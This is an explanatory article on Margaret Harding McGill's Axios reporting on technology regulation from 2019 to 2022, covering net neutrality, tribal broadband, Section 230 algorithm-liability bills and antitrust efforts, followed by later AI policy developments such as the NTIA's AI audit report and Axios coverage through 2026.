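# Margaret Harding McGill's reporting on algorithms and technology regulation for Axios, 2019–2022

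## Who is Margaret Harding McGill, and when did she report for Axios?

Margaret Harding McGill is a former journalist who covered the politics and policy of technology for the US news outlet Axios from October 2019 to early November 2022. In those years, Washington was arguing about large internet companies and about recommendation algorithms, the software that chooses which posts, videos or accounts a platform shows each user. Her last Axios article appeared on 2 November 2022, four weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and within days she had moved to the public affairs office of a federal agency. She therefore did not write the stories Axios ran from 2023 onward about AI bills, executive orders on AI and state AI laws.

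Axios launched in 2017 under founders who had left Politico, the political news organisation where McGill also worked. It publishes very short articles and many email newsletters. The five newest stories on her Axios author page, *Margaret Harding McGill*, have estimated reading times of one to three minutes.

Some of her stories also went out in Axios Login, the company's daily technology newsletter. Its writers summarised a colleague's story and named the colleague in the text, so a newsletter under another writer's name can contain a story of hers. The top item in the 4 November 2021 edition was a nonprofit's plan to put free WiFi in apartment buildings, and its opening sentence named McGill (Axios, 2021). Axios renamed the newsletter Axios AI+ in July 2023, eight months after she left.

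McGill reported on the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) for years and then went to work for the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA). The FCC is an independent agency that regulates telephone, broadcast and broadband services, and its commissioners make binding rules by majority vote. The NTIA is part of the Commerce Department. It advises the president on telecommunications and internet policy and manages the federal government's use of the radio spectrum, as the NTIA (2018) told a Senate committee. The two agencies work on many of the same subjects, including broadband, but only the FCC writes rules for private companies.

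### From Pittsburgh police to telecommunications

According to State of the Net's *Margaret Harding McGill* (2017), a speaker biography for an internet policy conference, McGill graduated from Michigan State University and spent five years at the Pittsburgh Tribune-Review, a daily newspaper, covering the city's police and other law enforcement agencies in western Pennsylvania. She then moved to Washington and wrote about telecommunications for Law360, a legal news service. When she moderated a session at the conference on 23 January 2017, she was already a technology reporter for Politico Pro, Politico's subscription service for policy professionals. Her starting dates at the Tribune-Review, Law360 and Politico are not on record, so only the order of her jobs before 2017 is certain.

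At Law360 she began covering the subject she kept for the rest of her time in journalism. At Politico she covered net neutrality, mergers and the growing antitrust scrutiny of technology companies, according to *McGill joins Axios as tech reporter*, a notice by Mariam Ahmed (2019) on the trade site Talking Biz News. Ahmed highlighted a scoop about the FCC and a prize-winning article about broadband on Native American lands from her time there.

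### The FCC's plan to repeal net neutrality

Net neutrality is the principle that an internet provider must treat all web traffic alike, without blocking or slowing some sites or selling others a faster route to the customer. In 2015, under President Obama, the FCC turned this principle into binding rules by reclassifying internet providers under Title II of the Communications Act. AppleInsider's *FCC looks to scrap net neutrality rules, report says* briefly describes the change. Title II covers common carriers, such as traditional telephone companies, and gives the FCC close oversight of how they treat customers. Title I covers "information services", over which the agency has much less power. Most of the FCC's authority to enforce the net neutrality rules rested on the Title II classification, so anyone who wanted to undo the rules could challenge it.

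Ajit Pai, the Republican whom President Trump made FCC chairman in January 2017, moved to repeal the net neutrality rules. He released a first proposal in April, and the commission voted 2–1 in May to advance it. About 22 million public comments followed, many of them after the comedian John Oliver urged his television audience to write in. Republicans argued that the Obama-era FCC had exceeded its authority and that strict rules discouraged companies from building networks. Defenders of the rules feared paid "fast lanes", which a large video service could afford and a new competitor could not. Apple, Amazon and Google supported keeping net neutrality. A few years later, when McGill was at Axios, members of Congress introduced bills targeting the same three companies.

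By mid-November 2017, the only open questions were the timing and how much of the 2015 order would survive. On Monday 20 November, Politico reported, citing sources close to the matter, that Pai would seek to remove the rules completely and that the commission would vote in December. Other outlets repeated Politico's report, including The Hill in *FCC chair to push for complete repeal of net neutrality*. Pai confirmed the plan on 21 November. He set the vote for 14 December and said the FCC would also stop states and cities from adopting similar protections, according to Reuters' *The FCC Is Killing Net Neutrality* (2017). Overriding state law with federal law is known as preemption. The commission approved the repeal on 14 December.

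Ahmed called McGill the first reporter to break the news of the FCC's repeal plans, but that is true only of the extent of the repeal. Four days before the Politico report, two people briefed on Pai's plans told Reuters that he would call a final vote to reverse the 2015 order, according to Reuters' *The FCC’s Plan to End Net Neutrality Is Coming Next Week* (2017). The Wall Street Journal reported a few hours before Politico that a final proposal was due that week. Politico added, correctly, that the plan was a full repeal that would leave none of the core rules in place.

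McGill's personal credit for the scoop is also less well documented than the scoop itself. The Hill and AppleInsider both cited Politico without naming a reporter. Her name comes from Talking Biz News, which published notices when she joined Axios and when she left. Both notices contain the same sentence about the FCC, so they count as a single source. There is no competing claim, though, and the story fell within her beat.

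### Broadband on Native American lands

The evidence for the prize is much firmer. The Society for Advancing Business Editing and Writing (SABEW) gives annual Best in Business awards. Its *2018 Best in Business contest winners and honorees* lists Politico's "The least connected people in America" as the technology winner among medium-sized news organisations, with McGill as the only named contributor.

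McGill's article was about people who could not get a decent internet connection. In SABEW's *Technology; Medium*, the judges praised its detailed on-the-ground reporting. They concluded from it that the lack of broadband was disproportionately harming Native Americans, and that poor federal policy and planning were largely to blame.

As of December 2016, 35.4 percent of people living on tribal lands had no access to fixed broadband, compared with 7.7 percent of all Americans, according to the FCC. The law firm Brownstein Hyatt Farber Schreck's *The Challenge of Increasing Broadband Access on Tribal Lands* (2018) quoted these figures with a warning from Congress's audit office that the FCC's method probably overstated access. The FCC counted a whole census block as served if a provider could reach a single location in it. Blocks can be very large in thinly settled areas, so the true gap was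 probably wider than the official one.

The SABEW judges' explanation for the gap was not the only one. *Tribal Broadband* (2018), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress, emphasized poverty and remote, often rugged terrain, which together give companies little commercial reason to build. The two explanations are fairly compatible, because where no company will build for profit, getting people connected depends on how well the government designs its subsidies. Brownstein Hyatt Farber Schreck described the federal money for tribal networks as only "theoretically available".

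McGill's net neutrality scoop depended on sources close to a regulator, but for the tribal broadband story she went to see how people fared under the policies that regulators and Congress had made. She often wrote about internet access at Axios, and it was the subject of her last article there.

### The dates of her time at Axios

Ahmed's notice of McGill's move from Politico to Axios appeared on 7 October 2019. A week later, *Journalists on the move* (2019), a roundup by the public relations firm Agility PR Solutions, listed her as joining Axios as "Technology Policy Reporter". An edition of Axios Login from the same month includes her report that Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, would hold a hearing on 5 November about the exposure of Americans' data to foreign governments and cyberattacks. Concern about the Chinese social media firm TikTok was rising at the time.

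McGill left Axios between 2 and 8 November 2022, though her exact last day is not public. The newest story on her author page, about states hiring directors for their high-speed internet programmes, is dated 2 November. The Benton Institute's *Daily Digest 11/3/2022 (Long Driveway)* (2022), a daily list of broadband news, supports that date, as it included the story under her byline the next day. On 8 November, Chris Roush (2022) reported in *Axios tech reporter McGill joins government agency*, on Talking Biz News, that she had joined the NTIA's public affairs office. She worked normally until close to her departure, publishing five stories between 13 October and 2 November, including one on how Democrats' plans for large technology companies had shrunk.

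Axios seems not to have updated the description on her author page after she left. A copy from March 2026 still describes her as a technology reporter who covers the politics and policy of technology, but the list of stories beneath it stops in November 2022. In February 2025, a newsletter from Axios (2025) referred to her as someone who "previously was an Axios reporter".

That newsletter was an edition of Axios Pro: Tech Policy, part of the company's paid subscription service, Axios Pro. There is no evidence that McGill wrote for it, though it would be easy to assume she did. Her author page lists her at Axios and doesn't mention Axios Pro. She did work for Politico Pro, which is named in her 2017 speaker biography and in the caption of a February 2018 Politico staff photograph that Roush used with his notice.

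### After Axios

McGill was promoted to Deputy Director of the NTIA's Office of Public Affairs in April 2024. Alan Davidson (2024), then head of the agency, announced the appointment in *Building an NTIA to Meet This Historic Moment*, where he also listed AI policy among the agency's tasks. A public affairs office explains an agency's decisions to the press and the public. Anything the NTIA published about AI while she worked there was the agency's position and is not evidence of her journalism or her own opinions.

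She had left the agency by February 2025, when an Axios newsletter reported that she was director of policy engagement at Carnegie Mellon University. That line, which gives her name as Margaret McGill, without Harding, is the only evidence for the university post. There is no record of her returning to journalism.

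## What did she report about Congress's attempts to regulate algorithms and technology companies?

At Axios, McGill covered bills in Congress that would make online platforms legally responsible for what their algorithms recommend, as well as bills on competition, privacy and children's safety. Very few became law. Her main story about algorithms, *Congress vs. "the algorithm"*, covered a bill to weaken Section 230, the 1996 law that shields websites from liability for what their users post. The story was also the top item in Axios Login on 15 October 2021, which named her as the reporter.

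### Section 230 and personalised feeds

The main clause of Section 230 bars courts from treating an online service as the "publisher or speaker" of material that someone else provided. If a user libels someone on Facebook, that person can sue the user but not Facebook. Another clause protects services that remove objectionable material in good faith.

The law dates from before personalised feeds were common, and people later disputed whether selecting a post for one person still counts as publishing. The Congressional Research Service's *Liability for Algorithmic Recommendations* (2023) describes how courts have ruled on this. In *Force v. Facebook* (2019), a federal appeals court held that it does count, because publishers have always arranged and distributed other people's material. Robert Katzmann, one of the three judges, dissented in part, arguing that the lawsuit was about the connections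 Facebook's algorithms made between people, not the content of any post.

McGill had written about Section 230 before the 2021 bill. In Axios' *Tech's liability shield becomes trade-deal flashpoint*, she reported that House Speaker Nancy Pelosi opposed extending the law's principles to Mexico and Canada through a trade agreement. In June 2020, she and her colleague Kyle Daly wrote *Weakening tech's liability shield builds bipartisan momentum*, about a week in which members of both parties pushed for changes to the law. President Trump wanted it repealed because he believed it let companies censor conservatives.

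The 2021 bill closely followed a Senate hearing on 5 October, at which Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager who had copied thousands of pages of internal documents, testified about the company. McGill covered the hearing in *Facebook whistleblower urges Congress to move against the company* (Axios, 2021). Haugen told the senators that Facebook knew its algorithms could lead teenagers to pro-anorexia content and could boost extreme posts because people react to them. Facebook replied that she had worked there for less than two years and had no direct reports, and that it was time for Congress to write standard rules for the internet. Senator Richard Blumenthal, the Connecticut Democrat who led the hearing, thought the bipartisan mood "augurs well" for passing a law.

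### How the Justice Against Malicious Algorithms Act would have worked

Ten days later Frank Pallone, the New Jersey Democrat who chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee, introduced the Justice Against Malicious Algorithms Act with three other Democrats. McGill reported that its central rule would remove a platform's Section 230 protection if the platform knowingly or recklessly used a personalised algorithm to recommend content that materially contributed to physical or severe emotional injury.

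The *Justice Against Malicious Algorithms Act of 2021* defines a personalised algorithm as one that "relies on information specific to an individual". A recommendation counts if such an algorithm materially raises the prominence of a post, page, group or account. The bill exempts results that respond directly to a user's search, services with five million or fewer monthly users, and infrastructure such as web hosting.

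McGill's shorthand for the bill's test, "knowingly or recklessly", makes the bill look less strict on platforms than it was. A platform met the test if it "knew or should have known" that it was making a personalised recommendation of the material. On a plain reading, the platform did not have to know that the material was harmful, and a company that runs a personalised feed could hardly deny knowing that it makes recommendations. The Congressional Research Service later made the same slip.

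Suppose a 15-year-old girl becomes seriously ill after reading a post, on a site with 50 million monthly users, that urges readers to starve themselves. The site would lose its protection if its software had moved the post to the top of her feed because she lingered on dieting videos, and if the post materially contributed to her illness, but it would keep its protection if she had found the post through the search box.

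If everyone who opened a public page about dieting saw the same post, the software used no information about the girl, and the site would keep its protection. The outcome is harder to predict if the software showed the post to all teenage girls, because it had to look up her age and sex, which are arguably "information specific to an individual". The bill did not say how to treat such a case, so a court would have had to decide.

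### The arguments for and against the bill

McGill quoted three people in favour of the bill. Jan Schakowsky, an Illinois Democrat and a sponsor of the bill, said platforms had recommended pro-eating-disorder accounts to teenagers, and that companies would no longer be able to tell a court "we're immune". Karen Kornbluh, of the German Marshall Fund, a think tank, thought the bill could push larger platforms to avoid amplifying harmful material. Roddy Lindsay, a former Facebook data scientist, expected the new legal risk to make companies weigh feeds designed to hold people's attention against simpler systems that let users control what they see.

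Schakowsky was right that a platform would lose its immunity defence, but it could still win the case. In the example, the girl's family would still have to show that the site had broken some other law or legal duty, such as the duty to take reasonable care. The site could also argue that the First Amendment protects its choice of what to recommend.

The opponents mostly disputed how companies would respond to the bill. Evan Greer, director of the digital rights group Fight for the Future, called it "well-intentioned" but "a total mess". Greer argued that platforms would still choose what people see, but would favour bland corporate material that lawyers had approved. This objection is serious because a company cannot tell in advance which post will contribute to an injury, so the simplest precaution is to stop recommending whole subjects. A platform that feared lawsuits over eating disorders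 might also bury people's posts about their recovery. The Congressional Research Service's *Social Media Algorithms* (2023) gives a similar warning about changing Section 230, and adds that established companies can afford court battles that new competitors cannot.

K. Dane Snowden, president of the Internet Association, a trade group for technology companies, told McGill that companies would hire fewer engineers and more lawyers. The Internet Association's *Statement On Justice Against Malicious Algorithms Act* argues more broadly that a bill with loose definitions could disrupt the algorithms that deliver email, suggest television shows and help to remove harmful posts. The point about email is weak, because delivering a message does not raise its prominence using personal information. The bill also would not have changed the clause that protects good-faith removals. Snowden's objection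 to the definitions is stronger, because the bill did set a low threshold for liability. Law professor Eugene Volokh wrote on his blog, The Volokh Conspiracy, that YouTube, for example, could be liable for recommending a defamatory video, since defamation often causes severe emotional injury.

Mary Anne Franks, a law professor at the University of Miami, accepted that the bill might reduce personalised recommendations but doubted that it would reduce harm. She thought companies would probably switch to algorithms aimed at groups, and that those aimed at teenage girls or white supremacists could be just as worrying. McGill had already reported on a version of this problem in May 2020, when she and Daly wrote about calls to stop political advertisers from targeting narrow groups of voters. Critics told Axios that such targeting was a key way of spreading misinformation.

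Franks's prediction depends partly on how a court would have read the bill. The bill might have covered her own two examples, because a platform usually has to use facts about individual people to find teenage girls or white supremacists. But a platform could have avoided the bill by choosing posts based on the page a visitor was reading, which might have reached much the same people.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation argued that personalised recommendations were not the real problem and called instead for a strong privacy law and more competition, including a serious discussion about breaking up Facebook. In *There Is No Bottom When It Comes to Section 230 Reform Proposals*, law professor Goldman was surprised that senior Democrats had put their names to such a poorly drafted bill and suspected that it was mostly for messaging.

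Neither side in McGill's story could cite how companies had responded to a similar law. Supporters based their case on a guess that companies would redesign their feeds, while opponents guessed that companies would censor more or find a way around the rule, though a large company might well have done all three.

### What happened to the bill and the question behind it

The bill never came to a vote. It went to the House Subcommittee on Communications and Technology, according to The Lobby's bill-tracking page *Justice Against Malicious Algorithms Act of 2021*. It lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2023. The Congressional Research Service counted six bills from the same Congress that would have removed protection for some algorithmic recommendations. Some were much narrower than Pallone's, and one covered only health misinformation during a public health emergency. By October 2023,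 members had reintroduced only one of the six.

The Supreme Court then had a chance to settle the question in *Gonzalez v. Google*. The plaintiffs argued that Google had helped the terrorist group ISIS by letting it use YouTube and by recommending its videos. An appeals court ruled in 2021 that Section 230 protected the recommendations, although one judge in the majority joined "reluctantly" because earlier decisions bound her. The Supreme Court agreed to hear the case, its first on Section 230. In May 2023 it ruled in a companion case, *Twitter v. Taamneh*, that the companies had not aided terrorism under the antiterrorism law the plaintiffs relied on. That ruling also defeated most of the claims in *Gonzalez*, so the Court sent the case back without interpreting Section 230.

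*Taamneh* also bears on the 2021 bill because the companies won without needing Section 230. A company could have defeated the claim of the family in the example the same way.

In November 2025, Senators John Curtis, a Utah Republican, and Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, introduced the Algorithm Accountability Act. They had been working together against political violence since the killing of conservative activist Charlie Kirk that September, according to Cronkite News' *Bipartisan bills target social media platforms* (2025). Their bill would require social media platforms to take reasonable care that their recommendation algorithms do not cause foreseeable bodily injury or death. Platforms that failed to do so would lose their Section 230 protection.

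The full text, in AGORA's *S3193 Algorithm Accountability Act 2025* (2025), differs from the 2021 bill in several ways that matter to the arguments McGill reported:

- Injured people could sue under the act itself, so they would not need to find another law that the platform had broken.
- The definition of a recommendation algorithm includes one that uses a user's "characteristics". That would make it much harder to escape the law by targeting teenage girls as a group.
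- Emotional injury does not count, which removes Volokh's example of the defamatory video.
- The exemption for search covers only the first set of results, and a separate exemption covers feeds in chronological order.
- The act would apply to social media platforms with at least one million registered users. The 2021 bill covered more kinds of online service but exempted those with up to five million monthly users.

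Greer's objection still applies. Public Knowledge's *Assessing Section 230 Reform Proposals in the 119th Congress* argues that most reform proposals make protection depend on "reasonable" efforts, which encourages platforms to take down anything that might cause trouble.

As of June 2026, the Senate bill was in the Commerce Committee with no vote scheduled, according to *Algorithm Accountability Act*, a page on the campaigning site ModernAction. The House version had gone to the Energy and Commerce Committee, according to PolicySoup's *Algorithm Accountability Act*. In March 2026, the Senate Commerce Committee held a hearing to mark 30 years of Section 230. Lima-Strong (2026) described the debate as "endlessly stuck in the mud" in *Senate Commerce Hearing on 30 Years of Section 230*. The courts moved faster than Congress, and a week after the hearing, Axios' *Mackenzie Weinger*, a current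 reporter's author page, listed a story that Meta and YouTube had lost a landmark trial over social media addiction on grounds of negligence.

### The bills to rein in Big Tech

McGill followed competition bills from planning until they stalled. In March 2021 she and Jonathan Swan interviewed David Cicilline, the Rhode Island Democrat who led the House's antitrust panel. He told Axios he would introduce perhaps ten or more small bills instead of one large one, because Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Google would find it harder to fight them all at once. He also hoped narrower bills would attract more Republicans.

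In the same edition of Axios Login, McGill reported on how the companies were preparing. Apple had hired Jesse Blumenthal from an organisation founded by the libertarian billionaire Charles Koch, and Reddit and Amazon had also recruited from free-market groups. McGill explained that progressives and populist conservatives were both attacking the industry, which left libertarians as its last allies in Washington. The libertarians' influence was shrinking too. Rachel Bovard, a former Senate aide, told her that the companies' usual argument for treating the internet as an exception no longer persuaded Congress.

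By January 2022 several of the antitrust bills had support from both parties, and McGill and Ashley Gold described the coming months as "make or break". Cicilline and Ken Buck, the senior Republican on his panel, told Axios that the bills had to move before the summer recess, after which members would turn to the midterm elections. Amazon complained that lawmakers were rushing and ignoring companies' concerns.

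The recess ended without a Senate vote on the main bills. On 14 October 2022, McGill assessed the Democrats' progress in *How Democrats' big plans for Big Tech shrank to tiny steps*, which Axios also ran under her name at the top of Login. Two months later, after she had left Axios, its *Tech legislation's 2022 scorecard* compared the year's bills with the final spending package, the last realistic chance to pass them.

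| Subject | Progress by October 2022 | Result in December 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Rules on how the largest companies treat competitors | Approved by committees in both chambers | Failed |
| Higher filing fees for large mergers | Passed by the House | A version included in the spending package |
| National privacy law | Approved by a House committee | Failed |
| Kids Online Safety Act | Approved by a Senate committee, with no matching House bill | Failed |

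The merger fee measure was the only one of the antitrust bills the House Judiciary Committee approved in June 2021 to pass Congress. Cicilline's plan for many small bills got that measure through, but the measure didn't restrict how the companies ran their businesses.

McGill gave several reasons for the failures. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, and the chamber was split 50–50. Covid, the economy and a large climate, health and tax package had taken up much of Congress's time. Pelosi worried that the privacy bill would weaken California's privacy law by preempting it. Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, blamed the companies, telling Axios that they "will stop at nothing" to keep their market power.

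The filibuster explains only some of this. The House has no filibuster, and the privacy bill had bipartisan support in committee there, but the Democratic Speaker had doubts about it. Nobody had introduced a House version of the Kids Online Safety Act. Klobuchar was the lead sponsor of one of the stalled antitrust bills, so she had an obvious reason to blame the other side. Still, the December scorecard also cited aggressive lobbying, partisan divisions, and disagreement about what the rules should be.

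McGill ended the October story by predicting that a Republican Congress could be an even bigger barrier, because Republicans tend to dislike new restrictions on markets. Children's safety has been a partial exception. Tech Policy Press' *House GOP Moves Ahead With Kids Online Safety Package as Democrats Balk* describes Republicans pushing a set of bills through a House committee while the Senate unanimously passed a separate children's privacy bill. But the senators leading the negotiations objected to the House's changes, so the package was unlikely to pass the Senate.

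### How she reported on legislation

McGill usually explained a bill in two or three plain sentences and put its exemptions in a separate passage called "The fine print". This made complicated proposals easy to follow, but it also led her to leave out the words "should have known". She then quoted named people who disagreed about the bill, including lawmakers, trade groups, campaigners, academics and former employees of the companies. Many of them had spoken to Axios directly.

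The balance of views in her stories varied with the subject. The story about Pallone's bill included three supporters and three critics, not all of them from the industry. In the October 2022 story, she quoted only Democrats and their spokespeople. That suits an article about why Democrats had achieved so little, but no Republican or company explained their opposition. The January 2022 story had included both.

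The newsletter versions of her stories were shorter and sometimes left out part of an argument. The Login version said that Franks expected companies to target groups, but only the full article explained why this worried her, using the examples of teenage girls and white supremacists.

The algorithms in these stories rank posts and target advertisements. No Axios story about facial recognition is known to carry her name.

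## What happened in AI policy after she left Axios, and who reported it?

Five months after McGill joined the NTIA's press office, the agency asked the public how to hold AI companies to account. Its request for comment of 13 April 2023 contained 34 questions, mostly about audits, assessments and certifications that could show whether an AI system is trustworthy. The agency received more than 1,440 replies, about 1,250 from individuals and about 175 from organisations, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy* (2024). Companies and trade associations wrote nearly half of the organisations' replies, advocacy groups 37 percent, and universities and other research bodies about 15 percent.

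The NTIA published its conclusions on 27 March 2024 in *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy Report* (Goodman, 2024), whose principal author was the law professor Ellen P. Goodman. The report described accountability as a chain. Developers first disclose how a system works and give outsiders access to it. Independent evaluators then test it, and regulators, courts or customers act on the findings. Disclosure alone does not make a company accountable if it faces no consequences for bad test results.

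### Audits modelled on financial audits

Goodman's central proposal was that federal agencies require independent evaluations of high-risk AI systems where necessary, with some systems evaluated before release and checked again afterwards. According to Roll Call's *US agency calls for audits of AI systems to ensure accountability*, Alan Davidson, the NTIA's head, compared the idea to financial audits, in which outside accountants check a public company's books against accepted accounting principles. He wanted the government to require audits of the riskiest systems, such as those that directly affect people's physical safety or health.

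An AI auditor could check whether a developer's claims about a system are true, or whether the system meets basic standards, such as those for safety, security and fairness. Suppose a company sells hospitals a program that it claims finds 95 percent of lung tumours on scans. An auditor could run the program on scans the company has never seen, count the tumours it misses, and check whether it misses more in women than in men. If the true figure were 80 percent, hospitals could stop buying the program, a regulator could step in, and a patient whose tumour it missed might be able to use the audit in court.

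The biggest difficulty is agreeing on standards. Accountants already share a set, but Goodman acknowledged that AI evaluators still had much more work to do on theirs. It is fairly easy to count missed tumours, but much harder to agree on a test for whether a general-purpose chatbot is safe. Davidson said a working system could take years to build, partly because the country would need a workforce of independent AI auditors.

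The NTIA also had no power to impose audits itself. Some agencies could already require independent evaluations in their own fields, but others might need new powers from Congress. In 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a new federal agency that could audit AI companies and license those developing high-risk systems.

The report contained eight recommendations, and several of them were meant to make audits practical:

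- Agencies would write guidelines for audits and auditors, and help to standardise what developers disclose, perhaps using labels like those on food.
- They would also advise on how existing liability law applies to AI and where it needs additions. Pallone's 2021 algorithm bill had dealt with a narrow part of that problem.
- The government would pay for staff, computing power, test data and research into evaluation methods.
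- A central body, or several existing ones, could keep registers of high-risk systems, harmful incidents and audits.
- Federal suppliers, contractors and grant recipients would have to manage their AI systems responsibly. Goodman thought this could spread good practice through the rest of the economy.

Goodman left copyright largely to the patent and copyright offices. The NTIA planned a separate report on models with widely available weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves.

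McGill's part in the inquiry and the report is unknown. The evidence shows only that she worked in the press office when the inquiry opened and when the report came out. The report thanks the NTIA's staff only as a group, and Davidson spoke to reporters about it.

### What became of the proposals under Trump

Several of the recommendations built on President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked on 20 January 2025. It is unclear whether the Trump administration ever formally rejected the NTIA's report, but it had different priorities. By April 2026, the Commerce Department, which includes the NTIA, was evaluating state AI laws that the administration considered "burdensome", according to The Next Web's *Trump wants to stop states from regulating AI* (2026).

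The idea of outside auditors returned in late 2026, in a weaker form. On 3 December, the chairs of the administration's AI task force and the leaders of AI companies set deadlines for parts of a nonbinding accord, including one to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month, according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The NTIA's plan would have let agencies force the developers of the riskiest systems to accept an audit, but the accord gives the government no such power if a company changes its mind.

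The independence of the government's own experts is also in doubt. In November 2026, staff at CAISSI, the Commerce Department's centre for AI safety, were reporting informally to a White House office, according to *AP sources* (2026), an Associated Press story published by PBS News. The centre is supposed to be an independent division of the department. Davidson had wanted auditors independent enough to check AI companies, but a government tester also needs some independence from politicians who may want a particular result.

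### Who took over the subject at Axios

Ashley Gold, who had written with McGill about the antitrust bills, was already covering technology policy at Axios when McGill left. Gold had joined in July 2020, according to *Axios hires Gold as tech policy reporter* (Ahmed, 2020), and, like McGill, had previously worked at Politico and the Pittsburgh Tribune-Review.

Maria Curi joined Axios less than four months after McGill left. Roush (2023), in *Axios hires Curi to cover tech policy*, reported that she came from Bloomberg Law, where she had covered cybersecurity and telecommunications, including the FCC. That is close to McGill's old beat at Law360. Roush said only that Axios had hired Curi to write for a technology policy newsletter, and didn't describe her as McGill's replacement.

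In the last edition of Axios Login, on 14 July 2023, its main writer, Ina Fried, promised that she and Ryan Heath would keep covering subjects other than AI in Axios AI+, including social media and efforts to limit the power of large technology companies. Gold and Maria Curi later wrote a more specialised newsletter, AI+ Government. According to her Axios author page, Curi covers regulators, the technology industry and how both approach AI.

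By February 2026, the AI team consisted of Fried, Gold, Curi and a new senior AI reporter, Madison Mills (Roush, 2026, *Mills to cover AI for Axios*). In August, Axios hired Bradley Olson from The Wall Street Journal to run its AI and technology coverage (Roush, 2026, *Axios hires Olson as ME for AI and technology coverage*).

Gold was still at Axios in June 2026. She has since left to become senior technology correspondent at the news site Semafor, according to WorldPing's *Semafor Taps Ashley Gold For Key Role Covering Technology*, a short summary of a report by the trade publication Deadline.

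### The main AI policy stories since 2023

In autumn 2023 Chuck Schumer, the Democratic Senate majority leader, held the AI Insight Forums, briefings meant to help senators write AI legislation. Biden signed his executive order on AI on 30 October that year. In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a state bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. No byline is confirmed for any Axios story about these events. Gold and Curi were covering technology policy at the time, so their names are the best search terms to start with.

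It is clearer who reported on the fight over preemption. In 2022 McGill reported Pelosi's worry that a national privacy law would override California's, and state AI laws later raised the same problem on a larger scale. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI rules from the Republican budget bill. Rosenberg (2025) reported in *Axios AI+* that the moratorium would have stopped states that wanted certain federal grants from enforcing such rules. The Next Web reported that states enacted 145 AI bills that year.

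The White House tried again in June 2026, negotiating a bill to override some state AI laws in return for supporting measures on deepfakes and children's safety, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). One of those measures was the Kids Online Safety Act, which had stalled when McGill wrote about it in October 2022. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, led the talks, and her spokesperson denied that the package would override every state law on AI or child safety. The next morning's Axios AM newsletter (2026) credited the scoop to Gold and Curi.

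No deal had emerged by October. Hashim and Irwin (2026) reported in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* that some Democrats feared Republicans would push through a bill of their own choosing between the November election and the start of the new Congress.

In October 2025, Hawley and Blumenthal, who both appeared in McGill's stories about data and social media, introduced the GUARD Act, which would bar companies from offering AI companions to minors. Mackenzie Weinger reported Hawley's views on AI and children the following March, according to her Axios author page. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that by September the two senators were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill.

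Federal testing of frontier models, the most capable AI systems, became a major story in May 2026. Ashley Gold's Axios author page lists three stories over two days about the administration's move towards testing. In the first week of June, Trump signed an executive order that included voluntary testing before a model's release. The White House completed a framework for the tests in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Outsiders therefore could not judge how demanding the tests were.

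In October the White House announced its task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* that the group had to reconcile "fiercely divided" factions in the Cabinet. She had also written several stories in June about a dispute between the White House and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

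These are the main Axios stories from 2026 on preemption, children and model testing with a confirmed reporter:

| Date in 2026 | Subject | Axios headline | Reporter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 March | Preemption | "Trump AI plan urges Congress to overrule states" | Mackenzie Weinger |
| 25 March | AI and children | "Exclusive: Sen. Hawley says AI profits don't justify 'destroying children's lives'" | Mackenzie Weinger |
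| 4 May | Model testing | "Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models" | Ashley Gold |
| 5 May | Model testing | "U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety" | Ashley Gold |
| 8 June | Preemption | "Scoop: White House, Hill relaunch effort to block state AI laws" | Ashley Gold and Maria Curi |
| 15 September | The Hawley–Blumenthal bill | "AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill" | Andrew Solender |
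| 6 October | White House AI task force | "Inside Trump's new AI playbook" | Maria Curi |
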